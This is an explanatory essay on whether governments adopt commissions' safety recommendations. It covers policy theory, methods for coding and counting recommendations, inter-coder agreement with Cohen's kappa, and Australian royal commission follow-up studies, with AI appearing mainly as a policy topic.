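# Do safety recommendations from expert commissions become policy?

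## What commissions do, and why safety advice might fare differently

A commission is a temporary body, or sometimes a single adviser, that a government, legislature or international organisation appoints to study a matter and recommend action. Commissions have looked into fires, hospital deaths, terrorist attacks, public debt and, in the past decade, artificial intelligence. Their members take evidence, write a report and disband. Hardly any commissions can carry out their own recommendations. Ministers and legislators decide what to do with the advice, and they usually adopt some of it, weaken some and take no action on the rest.

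A safety recommendation is advice whose main purpose is to prevent or limit harm, for example by testing, reporting or independent checks. If it forbids, limits or delays an activity, it is also a restraint recommendation. A promotion recommendation is mainly meant to fund, build or spread a technology. Governments may be more likely to adopt a report's promotion recommendations than its safety recommendations. Checking whether they are is mostly a matter of careful counting, but explaining why is harder because safety and promotion advice tend to differ in more than their purpose.

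In an invented case, a lithium battery site that stores electricity for the grid burns for three days, killing two firefighters. The government appoints a commission, which makes two main recommendations. Every site operator should have to pay an independent inspector to test its fire-suppression system once a year, and the government should spend £200 million on more battery sites because the country needs the storage. These recommendations differ in both purpose and instrument, meaning the kind of action required: money, a new body, voluntary guidance, disclosure, a binding duty or a ban. If the government spends the money but does not require the test, either difference could be the reason.

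### Four kinds of commission

After a fatal fire, a government is most likely to set up an inquiry. In Britain, as McKee, Pannell and Norris explain in *Public inquiries* (2025), ministers decide whether to hold one, pick the chair (usually a serving or former senior judge) and write the terms of reference. The inquiry then runs independently and in public. Inquiries are slow. The one into the fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats where 72 people died in 2017, took seven years, during which the country had five prime ministers and the department responsible had seven secretaries of state.

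Legislatures appoint commissions too. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2017) counted 107 that the US Congress created between 1989 and 2016. Of these, 85 studied a policy problem, 15 planned commemorations and seven investigated past events. One of the seven was the 9/11 Commission, so a legislature's commission can also be a disaster inquiry. Members of Congress choose some or all of the commissioners, who report back to Congress. Most congressional commissions have had 12 to 18 months to finish, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Use of Advisory Commissions Following Crises* (2020), while some commissions in the executive branch have reported within 90 days. Critics suspect that legislators often want distance from a hard decision more than they want advice, since they can take credit if the report is popular and blame the commissioners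 if it is not.

An expert group is made up of specialists chosen for their knowledge by a ministry or an international body. Some are temporary, like the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which began work in 2018. Others are standing bodies, like the committee of engineers and scientists that has advised American nuclear regulators on reactor safety since the 1950s. A standing group is not strictly a commission, since it does not disband, but its advice goes through the same process, and its members can ask the next year what happened to it.

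Finally, a minister may ask one person to review a subject. The British government, for example, asked the technology investor Matt Clifford for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which it published in January 2025. A lone adviser usually works close to the officials who will receive the advice and can find out beforehand what they would agree to. That probably raises the share of recommendations that ministers accept. It also makes the share less informative, because the adviser may leave out ideas that have no chance of being accepted.

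### From report to working rule

The official response comes first. A recommendation counts as accepted if ministers say they agree with it, which does not commit them to much. Recommendations from British inquiries are not binding, and Ireton (2025) explains in *Framing, Implementing, and Monitoring Public Inquiry Recommendations* that this is deliberate, because elected politicians should make the decisions and answer for them. The law on inquiries does not require a reply either. Under the monitoring process in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, institutions should normally publish their response within six months. If one does not, the Inquiry can only write to it, and then write again. So a minister can stop the battery test at this stage by refusing it or by not responding, and a finance minister can do the same out of public view.

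A government can also accept a recommendation without committing to do what it asks. In 2024 a House of Lords committee recommended that ministers should be accountable to Parliament for decisions not to hold an inquiry. The UK Government marked this "accept" in its *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025), but wrote underneath that it was a matter for Parliament and promised some guidance. The committee could not press the point because it had ceased to exist when it published its report.

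Next a recommendation needs a law or a budget. The £200 million needs a line in a budget that the legislature has to pass anyway, and the finance minister is the main person who can keep it out. The yearly test needs a statute, unless an existing one already gives a regulator the power. Many more people have a say in a statute, including the ministers who ration parliamentary time, the committee members who propose amendments, and the members of the majority, who may not turn up to vote. The Grenfell inquiry recommended a single regulator for the construction industry, and the government accepted. According to the UK Government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026), officials had by then finished a consultation and moved the existing Building Safety Regulator into a new body. The statute for the single regulator was due between 2027 and 2029, "when Parliamentary time allows", and the regulator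 in 2028 or 2029, at least eleven years after the fire.

(Congress has occasionally tied its own hands at this stage. In 1988 it set up a commission to choose military bases for closure, under a law that made Congress accept or reject the whole list, so that no member could quietly save the base at home. Few commissions get terms like that.)

A recommendation is enacted once it is in a law, a binding rule or an approved budget. But a statute on battery fires is likely to leave the details to a regulator, whose officials must write rules on what counts as a test, which sites need one and who counts as independent. Operators will have views on these rules and can also go to court. The officials may exempt smaller sites, delay the start date by three years, or let an operator's own engineers do the testing. The recommendation is then diluted, meaning that the government has adopted it in a weaker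 form that is narrower, later, voluntary instead of mandatory, or without enforcement.

After that, somebody has to do the testing. If the finance ministry will not pay for staff, or the country has nine qualified inspectors for 400 sites, the tests will not happen even though the rule exists. Written assurances are a poor guide to whether they do. The Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries why recommendations too often go unheeded* describes safeguarding boards that are assured others have acted on their recommendations, then look more closely and find "a completely different picture on the ground". The battery test is in operation only when inspectors are carrying it out, and it survives only if it reaches that stage with its main requirement, a yearly test by someone independent, intact.

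Enforcement comes last. If an operator skips the test, the regulator may or may not fine it. The people who can undo the recommendation at this stage are the regulator's managers, the ministers who appoint them and set their budget, and the judges who hear appeals.

### Purpose, instrument or timing

If safety advice has a poor record, one explanation would be that governments disfavour it because its purpose is safety. The best theoretical support comes from James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist who classified policies by who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson 1980) explains that, in Wilson's scheme, each can fall on a few people or spread over many. Teaching notes from Stanford GSB (2001) list his names for the four combinations, and each combination matches something a battery commission might recommend.

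| Who pays | Who gains | Wilson's name | Battery example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Few | Client politics | A £200 million fund for builders of battery sites |
| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | A yearly fire test at the operators' expense |
| Few | Few | Interest-group politics | A duty on grid companies to connect new battery sites within six months |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Tax money for better-equipped fire brigades |

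The operators know what the test will cost them and are few enough to hire one lobbyist, while the people it would save do not know who they are. Political economists who follow Mancur Olson's work on collective action conclude that such a public will nearly always lose, because each member has little at stake and hopes somebody else will do the work. Melnick's *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998) sets out this argument in order to dispute it. Wilson did not think safety must lose either. Gustavsson reports that Wilson's example against the power of organised groups was car safety, on which Congress legislated in the 1960s over the objections of well-organised businesses. Wilson's scheme supports the purpose explanation only to the extent that the benefits of safety are nearly always spread thinly over many people, which seems true, and that nobody speaks for those people, which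 varies.

The instrument explanation says that purpose is beside the point: safety advice fares worse only because it more often needs binding rules. It goes back to Theodore Lowi, who held that the type of policy determines the politics around it, and that policies differ above all in how the state coerces. In Lowi's *Four Systems of Policy, Politics, and Choice* (1972), distributive policy covers things like subsidies and land grants, where coercion is remote because the cost disappears into general taxation. Regulatory policy applies coercion directly to the conduct of individuals and firms. (Lowi had two further types: redistributive policy, such as a progressive income tax, and constituent policy, which includes setting up a new agency.)

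Lowi tested this by counting floor amendments to bills in Congress, mostly from around 1950 to 1961. Members offered an average of 5.8 amendments to each of 22 distributive bills and 12.8 to each of 15 regulatory ones. The House made significant changes against the sponsor's wishes to none of the distributive bills, but to 67 per cent of the regulatory ones, or ten bills. The gap is large, but the sample is small. The figures suggest that legislators will alter a binding safety duty more than a grant, but they do not show that legislators will reject it, and some of the amendments may have made a bill tougher.

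The choice of instrument alone could affect whether a recommendation becomes policy, even if nobody opposed safety. Suppose every recommendation has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each stage intact. The fire test has to clear all five stages, so its chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The building fund needs only a favourable response, a budget line and somebody to pay out the money, so its chance is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent.

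The British government's reply to the Lords committee provides a small real example. Several recommendations would have written into the Inquiries Act things that ministers already did, such as getting a senior judge's consent before appointing a serving judge to an inquiry. The government called this standard practice and was "minded to accept" it in principle, but would not commit to changing the law. It accepted most of the recommendations that needed only guidance without qualification. These were points of procedure with no safety lobby or industry on either side, which makes the pattern suggestive. But this is only one document, and the two outright refusals concerned ministers' control over an inquiry's terms of reference, where ministers had their own reasons to say no.

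Safety recommendations usually impose binding duties and promotion recommendations usually don't, so the exceptions help show whether purpose or instrument explains which ones governments adopt. Money for fire brigades is a safety measure that binds no one. If governments fund it as readily as they fund new battery sites, that supports the instrument explanation; if they neglect it, that supports the purpose explanation. The duty to connect battery sites within six months is the reverse case, a promotion measure that binds. Sorting real recommendations this way takes judgement. Wilson complained that Lowi's types were hard to tell apart except in extreme cases, and Gustavsson found a gap in Wilson's own scheme, because who pays depends on the starting point. Imposing a fire test costs a few operators money, but once the test exists, abolishing it saves those same operators money.

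The timing explanation holds that advice succeeds when it arrives shortly before or after a crisis, and that purpose and instrument matter less. Wilson thought that important new policies needed a shift in opinion, which "dramatic or critical events" could bring about. Tama (2011) gives the best-known example in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*. In January 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years. The new administration largely ignored the report. The attacks of 11 September revived its main proposal. Journalists took up the report again, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill based on the proposal, and in November 2002 the Department of Homeland Security was created, merging some 22 organisations with 180,000 employees.

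That strongly suggests a crisis can matter, but does less to show that nothing else does. Congress adopted a reorganisation of government, which put no new duty on any industry. A rule with a well-organised opponent might not have been adopted, even in a crisis. Timing is also a problem for the slowest commissions. McKee and colleagues note that the political impetus for reform can wane while an inquiry is still sitting, and a binding rule then needs years of consultation and drafting.

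### Reasons to expect the opposite

There is a decent case that safety advice should do better than other commission advice, partly because it is popular. Melnick cites polling from 1989 in which about 70 per cent of Americans agreed that environmental standards "cannot be too high" and that improvement must continue regardless of cost. Most voters pay no attention to the details of regulation, but legislators know that a campaigner can draw their attention to it. Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate, did this by labelling votes in Congress as for or against the consumer. After a few successes, the threat of such a label was often enough to influence legislators.

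Safety rules also cost the state little. The building fund costs the treasury £200 million, while the fire test costs it only a small inspectorate and the operators pay the rest. A finance minister who is short of money might well prefer the test. Refusing is awkward too, and few ministers will openly reject a recommendation when two firefighters are dead, their families are at the press conference, and a judge has said in public what would have prevented the deaths. Some firms may even support the rule, since a large operator that already tests every year loses nothing if its smaller rivals have to start.

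Most of these pressures are strongest early on. They affect the official response and perhaps the vote, when cameras are present, but have much less effect on a technical consultation about inspection intervals four years later. Melnick recalls Marver Bernstein's 1955 argument that regulation begins in brief bursts of public agitation, after which attention fades and the regulator drifts towards good relations with the firms it oversees. Melnick thinks American environmental law largely avoided this because it set strict deadlines and gave citizens the right to sue. But if Bernstein was even half right, safety advice will appear more successful when measured by how many recommendations are accepted than by how many become rules that inspectors enforce.

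A recommendation's survival doesn't show that it was good. Commissioners can be wrong, and they can have their own agendas. Ireton accepts that governments may have good reasons to reject a recommendation, or to abandon an accepted one that proves unworkable, but asks them to explain why. If the battery fire began in faulty wiring that the yearly test would not have caught, the minister is right to reject the test. Bad rules can also survive. In 1977 environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States together got Congress to require scrubbers, which clean the exhaust of coal-fired power stations. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, whose study Melnick cites, judged that the requirement was worse for the economy and the air than the obvious alternatives.

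## Sorting recommendations so that safety and funding can be compared

Testing whether governments treat safety advice worse than promotion advice requires two labels for every recommendation, one for its purpose and one for its instrument. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, describe a database of AI laws in which annotators record the harms a law addresses, such as physical injury, separately from its governance strategies, such as evaluation or disclosure. The same approach works for commission reports, though it needs rules for the many awkward cases.

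### From report to labelled list

The researcher starts by listing every recommendation, including those that ministers ignored and newspapers never mentioned. A report's own numbering helps, but one number can cover two recommendations. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), for example, has a single recommendation to keep funding the country's AI Safety Institute and to clarify quickly how the state will regulate the most advanced models. The researcher counts these as two recommendations because the government could fund the institute without regulating the models.

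In general, if the government could do one part of a recommendation without the other, each part should get its own row. But splitting can go too far. In *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which is about turning policy documents into machine-readable rules, annotators break passages down into "atomic" rules and record the conditions, exceptions and evidence for each. At that level, "a yearly test by an independent inspector" might become two rules. The main requirement should stay in one row. A yearly test by the operator's own engineers is a diluted version of what the battery commission wanted, and counting it as one success and one failure would hide that.

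Each row should also contain the report's exact words so that others can check the labels. The coders for *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) copied the passage that supported each code.

The coder next records each recommendation's purpose as safety, promotion or other, and marks any safety recommendation that is also a restraint. Headings are a poor guide to purpose. The British plan's section on "safe and trusted" AI, for example, includes a copyright reform meant to help AI developers. Imagining that the danger has gone away works better. If batteries could not burn, nobody would want the fire test, so its purpose is safety. The building fund would make as much sense as before, so its purpose is promotion. If a recommendation would lose about half its point, the coder should choose the stronger purpose and mark the row as mixed.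 The researcher can later check whether the results change without the mixed rows.

The instrument label is one of the six kinds of action, from money to a ban. Many recommendations need more than one. The fire test, for example, needs both a duty on operators and a budget for inspectors. The coder should then use the action that is hardest to get adopted, which here is the duty.

The coder should finish sorting the recommendations before learning what happened to them, because someone who knows that ministers dropped a proposal may classify it as a restraint for that reason.

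### Counting equally or by importance

If every row counts the same, the researcher cannot tilt the result by deciding what matters, and other people can repeat the count. The drawback is that commissions make many minor recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the battery commission recommends the yearly test and five small safety measures, such as a new incident form and a training day. The government adopts the five and drops the test. If all six count equally, 83 per cent of the safety advice was adopted. If the test counts ten times as much as each small measure, the figure is 5 out of 15, or 33 per cent. Most people worried about battery fires would find the second figure more informative.

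But the weight of ten was arbitrary, and a researcher who picks weights after reading the government's response can get almost any answer. If the commissioners marked some recommendations as priorities, weights based on those are safer, though the priorities may be partly tactical. Recommendations could also be weighted by cost, but that would make promotion advice look more important simply because so much of it is spending.

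The best practice is probably to count all recommendations equally, then repeat the count using only those the commissioners considered priorities, and publish both results. A large difference between the two could mean that the government took the easy advice and left the rest. If a recommendation is split into four parts, each part should count as a quarter so that the recommendation isn't counted four times.

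### Hard cases

A recommendation to pay for a safety institute is a safety recommendation whose instrument is money. Its purpose is safety because the institute would have little to test if AI posed no danger. This holds even though the money is spent on technology and Matt Clifford, who wrote the British plan, partly defended the AI Safety Institute as a source of international influence. Such cases help show whether a recommendation's purpose or its instrument explains its adoption. The coder should mark recommendations to "continue" funding something, since these may need no new decision and could make safety recommendations look more influential than they are.

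A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which firms try out products under relaxed rules. Whether it counts as promotion or restraint depends on the previous rules. If the law would have kept the product off the market, the sandbox is promotion. The British plan recommends sandboxes of this kind to promote products such as drones and driverless vehicles. If firms could already sell the product without supervision, a compulsory trial is a restraint, because it adds a check and delays sales. Sandboxes are also hard to classify by instrument, because none of the six kinds covers lifting a rule. The closest is a binding duty, since loosening a statute takes a new statute, just as tightening one does. A mark shows that the recommendation loosens a duty, which matters because loosening and tightening have different opponents.

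British regulators already have a "Growth Duty". A recommendation to create such a duty would be promotion through a binding duty, a combination that is useful because it is rare. However, this duty binds public bodies, and no company has to pay for it. Comparing it with a fire test that private operators must pay for would be misleading, so the coder should also record who has to obey. It also helps to record who can enforce the duty. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) separates a duty on an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. It finds that a state framework in North Carolina directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but creates no enforceable right, so a resident who never gets the notice cannot use the framework to demand one.

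Recommendations on the same topic can have opposite purposes. The think tank IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from public submissions to the White House, which was preparing a national AI plan. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), 194 of them concerned export controls. Most called for stronger or more effective controls, through measures such as new limits on certain chips or a bigger budget for the agency that enforces them, but many others called for faster licences and less harm to American companies. Sorting also depends on the reason for a control. Blocking chip sales to keep a weapon out of someone's hands is a restraint, but a ban meant only to protect a commercial lead is not a safety recommendation, even though it limits the same activity.

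The coder should label guidance that no one is required to follow as safety if it aims to prevent harm, but should label its instrument as voluntary guidance, however stern the wording. These labels should describe what the commissioners recommended. If a later government turns the guidance into law, the coder should record that separately as an outcome.

| Recommendation | Purpose | Instrument | Also mark |
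|---|---|---|---|
| Keep funding a safety institute | Safety | Money | Continues existing policy |
| Sandbox for products the law keeps off the market | Promotion | Binding duty | Loosens a rule |
| Compulsory trial for products already on sale | Restraint | Binding duty | Binds firms |
| Duty on regulators to promote growth | Promotion | Binding duty | Binds public bodies only |
| Ban on exporting a chip that could help build weapons | Restraint | Ban | Binds firms |
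| Faster export licences for trusted partners | Promotion | Binding duty | Loosens a rule |
| Official advice on testing, with no duty to follow it | Safety | Voluntary guidance | None |

### Whether two coders agree

Two careful people will still label some rows differently, and if they disagree often, the labels are unreliable. Usually, both work alone and a third person settles the disagreements. For *Executable Governance for AI*, the raters first completed 30 practice items so that the team could fix unclear instructions.

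AI can do much of the labelling, but using it makes the second coder more important. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of Australian universities' rules on generative AI, a researcher coded 201 rows with help from an AI agent. The second coder used no AI and could not see the first coder's labels or reasons. Two runs of the same model would be a much weaker check because they would tend to make the same mistakes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes a system that takes less work, in which AI-assisted records flagged as low-confidence go to two researchers. That seems sensible for a large database, but it won't catch errors the AI makes confidently.

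The simplest measure of agreement is the share of rows on which both coders chose the same label. This is too generous, because two people who labelled at random would agree on some rows as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the coders did no better than chance. Suppose two coders sort 50 recommendations into safety and other, with these invented results:

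| | Second coder: safety | Second coder: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: safety | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| First coder: other | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 16 | 34 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 42 of the 50 rows, so the observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.84. Each coder labelled 16 rows (32 per cent) as safety and the rest (68 per cent) as other. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would both have chosen safety 0.32 × 0.32 of the time and other 0.68 × 0.68 of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is about 0.565. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565), or about 0.63.

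Whether a kappa of 0.63 is good depends on the scale. Kappa is common in medical research, where *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells* counts anything from 0.6 upwards as substantial agreement, while *Antibody Response against Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, a review of vaccine studies, counts agreement as strong only above 0.80. For sorting recommendations by purpose, 0.63 is probably enough to proceed, provided that the researcher closely examines the eight disputed rows.

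The disputed rows can matter more than the kappa. Suppose both coders labelled the same 12 recommendations as safety, and four of them survived, a rate of 33 per cent. If all eight disputed recommendations are also about safety, the rate could be anywhere from 20 per cent (4 of 20) to 60 per cent (12 of 20), depending on how many of the eight survived. So the researcher should calculate survival rates under each coder's labels as well as the agreed ones.

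Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one label is rare, which is likely in a report with little safety advice. If the coders still disagreed on eight rows, but both chose "safety" on only one row and "other" on 41, they would still agree on 84 per cent of rows. Chance agreement would rise to 82 per cent, however, and kappa would fall to 0.11. Gaikwad and colleagues had a milder case, with 97.0 per cent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.808, which implies chance agreement of about 84 per cent.

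This sensitivity is one reason researchers cannot reliably compare kappas across studies, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns. According to *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, the standard version also works only for two coders and suits categories with no natural order. It can therefore be used for purpose and instrument, each of which needs its own kappa. Gwet's AC1 is an alternative for very lopsided labels. Arnold and colleagues had two separate pairs of people label 21 documents and reported an AC1 of 0.83 overall, but as low as 0.43 for some labels.

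### Comparing within instruments

Once each recommendation is labelled by purpose and instrument, a researcher can check whether an apparent bias against safety comes from the type of instrument used. Suppose there are two sets of 40 recommendations, again with invented numbers. Funding measures are adopted 80 per cent of the time and binding rules 30 per cent, whatever their purpose, so there is no bias against safety itself in this example.

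| | Money: survived | Binding rules: survived | All: survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 8 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 17 of 40 (42.5%) |
| Promotion | 24 of 30 | 3 of 10 | 27 of 40 (67.5%) |

The last column shows a gap of 25 points, but within each instrument the gap is zero. The overall gap arises entirely because three-quarters of the safety measures were binding rules, while three-quarters of the promotion measures were funding. A journalist with only the totals could mistake this gap for evidence that ministers favour growth over safety.

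The mix can also hide a real bias. Suppose the mix is reversed, so that safety has 30 money measures and 10 binding rules while promotion has 10 and 30, and that ministers do dislike safety. Safety's money measures survive 70 per cent of the time and promotion's 90 per cent. For binding rules, the rates are 20 and 40 per cent. Overall, 23 of the 40 safety measures survive, compared with 21 of the 40 promotion measures, so safety comes out slightly ahead despite being 20 points behind on both instruments.

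Real reports rarely contain enough recommendations for a precise comparison. If three of ten binding promotion measures survive, the rate is 30 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. Pooling several commissions gives bigger numbers but mixes governments and years. The instrument categories are also broad, so a duty to file a form and a duty to shut down a factory both count as binding. If safety duties tend to cost more, cost will explain some of the gap between safety and promotion measures in that category.

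A deeper objection is that the instrument is often part of the purpose. A commission recommends a binding fire test because it expects some operators to skip a voluntary one. If preventing harm usually takes compulsion, a government that avoids compulsion will leave people less safe, whatever its ministers think about safety. The people living next to the battery site therefore have good reason to care about the 42.5 per cent. Comparing recommendations that use the same instrument shows only whether ministers would treat a safety measure worse than a promotion measure that needed the same kind of action. That is useful to commissioners deciding how to word their advice, because it indicates whether changing the instrument is likely to help.

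### Advice that never reached the list

This sorting starts from a published report, and two kinds of selection have already taken place by then. One is by mandate. Ministers decide what a commission is for, and that largely determines how much safety advice it gives. The British government wanted a plan for AI opportunities, and Clifford's first principle was to "be on the side of innovators", so unsurprisingly most of the plan's recommendations promote AI. Even if ministers had adopted every safety measure in the plan, the country might have ended up with very little safety policy. The mandate probably also affects the kind of safety advice. Under a growth mandate, commissioners have reason to choose measures that make customers trust the technology, which industry may welcome, over measures that would slow it down.

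Public submissions suggest what a report could have contained. In the American exercise, IFP found 605 recommendations on gathering evidence about AI's risks, including mandatory testing by developers or outside auditors, and 1,129 on infrastructure (a recommendation could fall under more than one topic). A researcher could compare those proportions with the final plan's. But submissions are a filtered sample too. The White House had announced a plan to promote American leadership in AI, which must have influenced who wrote in and what they wrote, and the leading AI developers tended to avoid the subject of risk evidence.

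Selection by anticipation happens inside the commission, when members who expect a refusal leave out a proposal or water it down. (Members may also weaken a proposal because some of them dislike it, which is a different matter. The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence softened proposed limits on AI after members from industry objected, according to Thomas Metzinger, who sat on it.) Suppose that a commission has 20 safety ideas, of which ministers would adopt ten. If it publishes all 20, its survival rate is 50 per cent. If it correctly guesses eight that ministers would reject and leaves them out, the rate is ten out of 12, or 83 per cent. The cautious commission looks more successful, but the same ten measures go into operation in both cases, and the public never sees the eight ideas it left out.

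Some bodies negotiate openly with government. The Law Commission, the standing body that reviews the law of England and Wales, agreed a protocol with ministers in 2010 on how it and government departments should work together. One aim was to get government to implement more of its proposals. If the number rose afterwards, ministers might have become more diligent, or the commissioners might have moved towards projects ministers already wanted, and the count alone would not show which.

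Commissioners may also ask for more than they want because they expect ministers to bargain. If they recommend a test every six months in the hope of getting one a year, the yearly test will count as diluted even though they got what they wanted. It is hard to know how common this is, but drafts, minutes and interviews with former members can help when they exist.

Where the mandate is growth, commissioners probably drop doomed safety ideas more often than doomed promotion ideas. If so, the safety advice that remains is unusually easy to accept, and survival rates will understate any bias against safety. Researchers should therefore report the number of safety measures that reached operation as well as the share. Six measures out of 20 may protect the public more than two out of two.

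## Deciding whether a recommendation was enacted, diluted or dropped

Governments seldom announce that they have abandoned a recommendation they publicly accepted. To find out which measures were put into practice, a researcher has to follow each recommendation through the records, then ask people outside government what changed.

The collapse of HIH Insurance in March 2001 is a good worked example because the Australian government left unusually full records. HIH was the country's dominant insurer of professionals against negligence claims. A royal commission, the most formal kind of Australian public inquiry, made 61 recommendations in its April 2003 report.

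### The tracing procedure

Tracing a recommendation starts with the official response. The Australian Treasury (2003) published a response to all 61 of the HIH Royal Commission's recommendations that September. Recommendation 6 asked for a group that could quickly issue binding rules on how to apply accounting standards. The government answered "Accept" and promised to write to two accounting bodies. The researcher should record the promised action as well as the acceptance, because sending letters would not create binding rules. By May 2004, according to the Treasury's *Summary of Implementation of HIH Royal Commission Recommendations*, one of those bodies had objected, and the government was planning a panel that would settle individual disputes without issuing binding interpretations.

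Politicians can also accept recommendations too quickly for their acceptance to mean much. *Royal commission recommendations* (Wilkins and Phillimore, 2019) describes how the government agreed within days to act on all 76 recommendations of a later royal commission on banking, and how the opposition had promised to carry them out before it knew what they were.

Next the researcher looks for a statute or a budget line, and compares the text that passed with the commission's own wording. A bill is not enough, because legislators amend bills and many lapse. After the HIH report, the government gave the insurance regulator, APRA, an extra A$47.4 million over four years, and listed this as its response to four recommendations about training supervisors and making them more sceptical. The budget is proof of the funding, but not of any change in how sceptical the supervisors were.

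If the statute leaves the details to a regulator, the researcher also needs to read the regulator's rules. In May 2004 Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, was still reading industry comments on a proposal that every insurer's actuary should report each year on the company's financial condition. The best way to find where a requirement was weakened is usually to read the draft rule, the industry's replies and the final rule, in that order.

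Evidence that a measure is operating is harder to get. It includes inspection logs, staff numbers, accounts and penalties, ideally collected by an auditor with the right to enter the department. Auditors in Northern Ireland tracked the recommendations of an inquiry into a failed heating subsidy. Civil Service World's *A better inquiries system is needed to deliver lasting change* reports that one of their biggest difficulties was departments "marking their own homework".

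The last step is to interview people outside government. For the battery test, these might be fire officers, site operators, insurers and neighbours, who would know whether inspectors turn up and whether anybody worries about failing the test. Interviews work best at the end because few people remember whether a particular clause became law, and the researcher can ask more specific questions after reading the documents.

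Each verdict needs different evidence:

| Verdict | Evidence needed | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | A published statement that the government agrees | A minister's praise for the report |
| Enacted | A statute, binding rule or approved budget containing the measure | A bill or a draft rule |
| In operation | Records or an audit showing that someone is doing the work | The rule itself, or a department's assurance |
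| Survives | Evidence of operation, and a match with the main requirement in the report | A match with the government's summary of the report |
| Diluted | Evidence of adoption, and a specific loss of scope, speed, force or enforcement | A change of wording that alters nothing |
| Dropped | A refusal, or no action by a time limit fixed in advance | Silence in the first year or two |
| Undecided | No refusal, and a time limit that is still running | A new promise after the limit has passed |

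Classifying a recommendation as "dropped" is unreliable when the only basis is that no record of action was found, because the researcher may have looked in the wrong place. The researcher should list what was searched and ask the responsible agency directly. Some outcomes will still be unknown. Researchers who followed up 288 child protection recommendations could not determine what had happened to 14 per cent of them.

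### Six Australian inquiries

Stark, Punter and Zarrabi applied a procedure much like this to 444 recommendations in a 2022 article in the *Australian Journal of Political Science*. They wanted to include every federal royal commission that had reported since 2000, but left at least five years between each report and their analysis so that the recommendations had time to take effect. One commission had made no recommendations, so they replaced it with an inquiry into an outbreak of horse flu, which had a different legal basis but worked in the same way.

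For each recommendation, they recorded the government's response and the evidence for classing it as implemented, partially implemented or not implemented. Where the documents were not enough, they contacted agencies. They then held 48 interviews, mainly with outsiders. For the building industry commission, these included labour lawyers, union and industry representatives, academics and people from think tanks. They turned to public servants only to fill gaps, because officials may be biased towards seeing success.

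They counted 201 recommendations (45 per cent) as implemented, but that includes 35 that governments had implemented only in part. The figure for full implementation is 166, or 37 per cent. The inquiries differed enormously:

| Inquiry | Recommendations | Implemented, wholly or partly |
|---|---|---|
| Equine influenza | 38 | 38 (100%) |
| Australian companies and the UN Oil-for-Food Programme | 5 | 5 (100%) |
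| HIH Insurance | 61 | 36 (59%) |
| Building and construction industry | 212 | 80 (38%) |
| Trade union governance and corruption | 79 | 30 (38%) |
| Home Insulation Program | 49 | 12 (24%) |

The building commission made almost half of all the recommendations, so it has the most influence on the overall rate. Without it the rate is 52 per cent, and if each inquiry counts equally, the average is 60 per cent. Without the horse flu inquiry, which was included only as a replacement, the overall rate falls to 40 per cent. "About half" is therefore a fair summary of these six inquiries, but it would be a poor prediction for another inquiry.

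Stark and colleagues did not sort the recommendations by purpose or instrument, so their figures don't show whether governments disfavour safety recommendations. Inquiries about preventing harm are among both the best and the worst results, and the contrast between two of them suggests that it matters who has to act. The horse flu inquiry mostly concerned import quarantine, which the federal government runs itself. The home insulation commission followed the deaths of four young installers in a federal subsidy scheme, and many of its recommendations needed the states to regulate workplaces.

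Stark and colleagues also note that the horse flu recommendations were specific and modest, and that an independent monitor, the former senior official Peter Shergold, gave the minister five progress reports. In the four inquiries with lower scores, they found two ways governments lost recommendations while appearing to accept them, which they call reframing and offloading.

### Reframing

Reframing means rewriting a recommendation in the official response so that it requires less. The home insulation commission made this easy by not numbering its recommendations. Stark and colleagues had to extract them from the chapters, and found 49. The government instead committed to six actions. In February 2016 the minister, Greg Hunt, announced in *Final Update on the Government's Response to the Royal Commission* that all six were "complete or moving to completion". The response therefore scores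 close to 100 per cent on the government's list but 24 per cent on the researchers'.

Stark and colleagues could link only two of the six actions directly to specific recommendations, those on safety in roof spaces and payments to insulation businesses. The commission had not recommended the payments to the families of the dead men, however justified they were. Other proposals were dropped, including one for the Australian Law Reform Commission to consider a law making people liable for defrauding government assistance schemes.

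Another of the six actions was a review of how government runs large programmes. That action was complete once Shergold, who led the review, handed in his report in August 2015. But 33 of the 49 recommendations were about reforming the public service, and completing a review does not by itself do that. Stark and colleagues found that the government did not extensively implement Shergold's proposals either. Shergold thought one reason was that their scope went well beyond the commission's.

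The researchers' list is also open to argument. Hunt said the commissioner had recommended a sixth action, a review of individual officials' conduct, but it is not one of the two actions that Stark and colleagues could match to a recommendation. When a report has no numbered list of recommendations, the denominator depends partly on how the researcher counts them. Someone who grouped the 33 public service recommendations into five would get a different rate.

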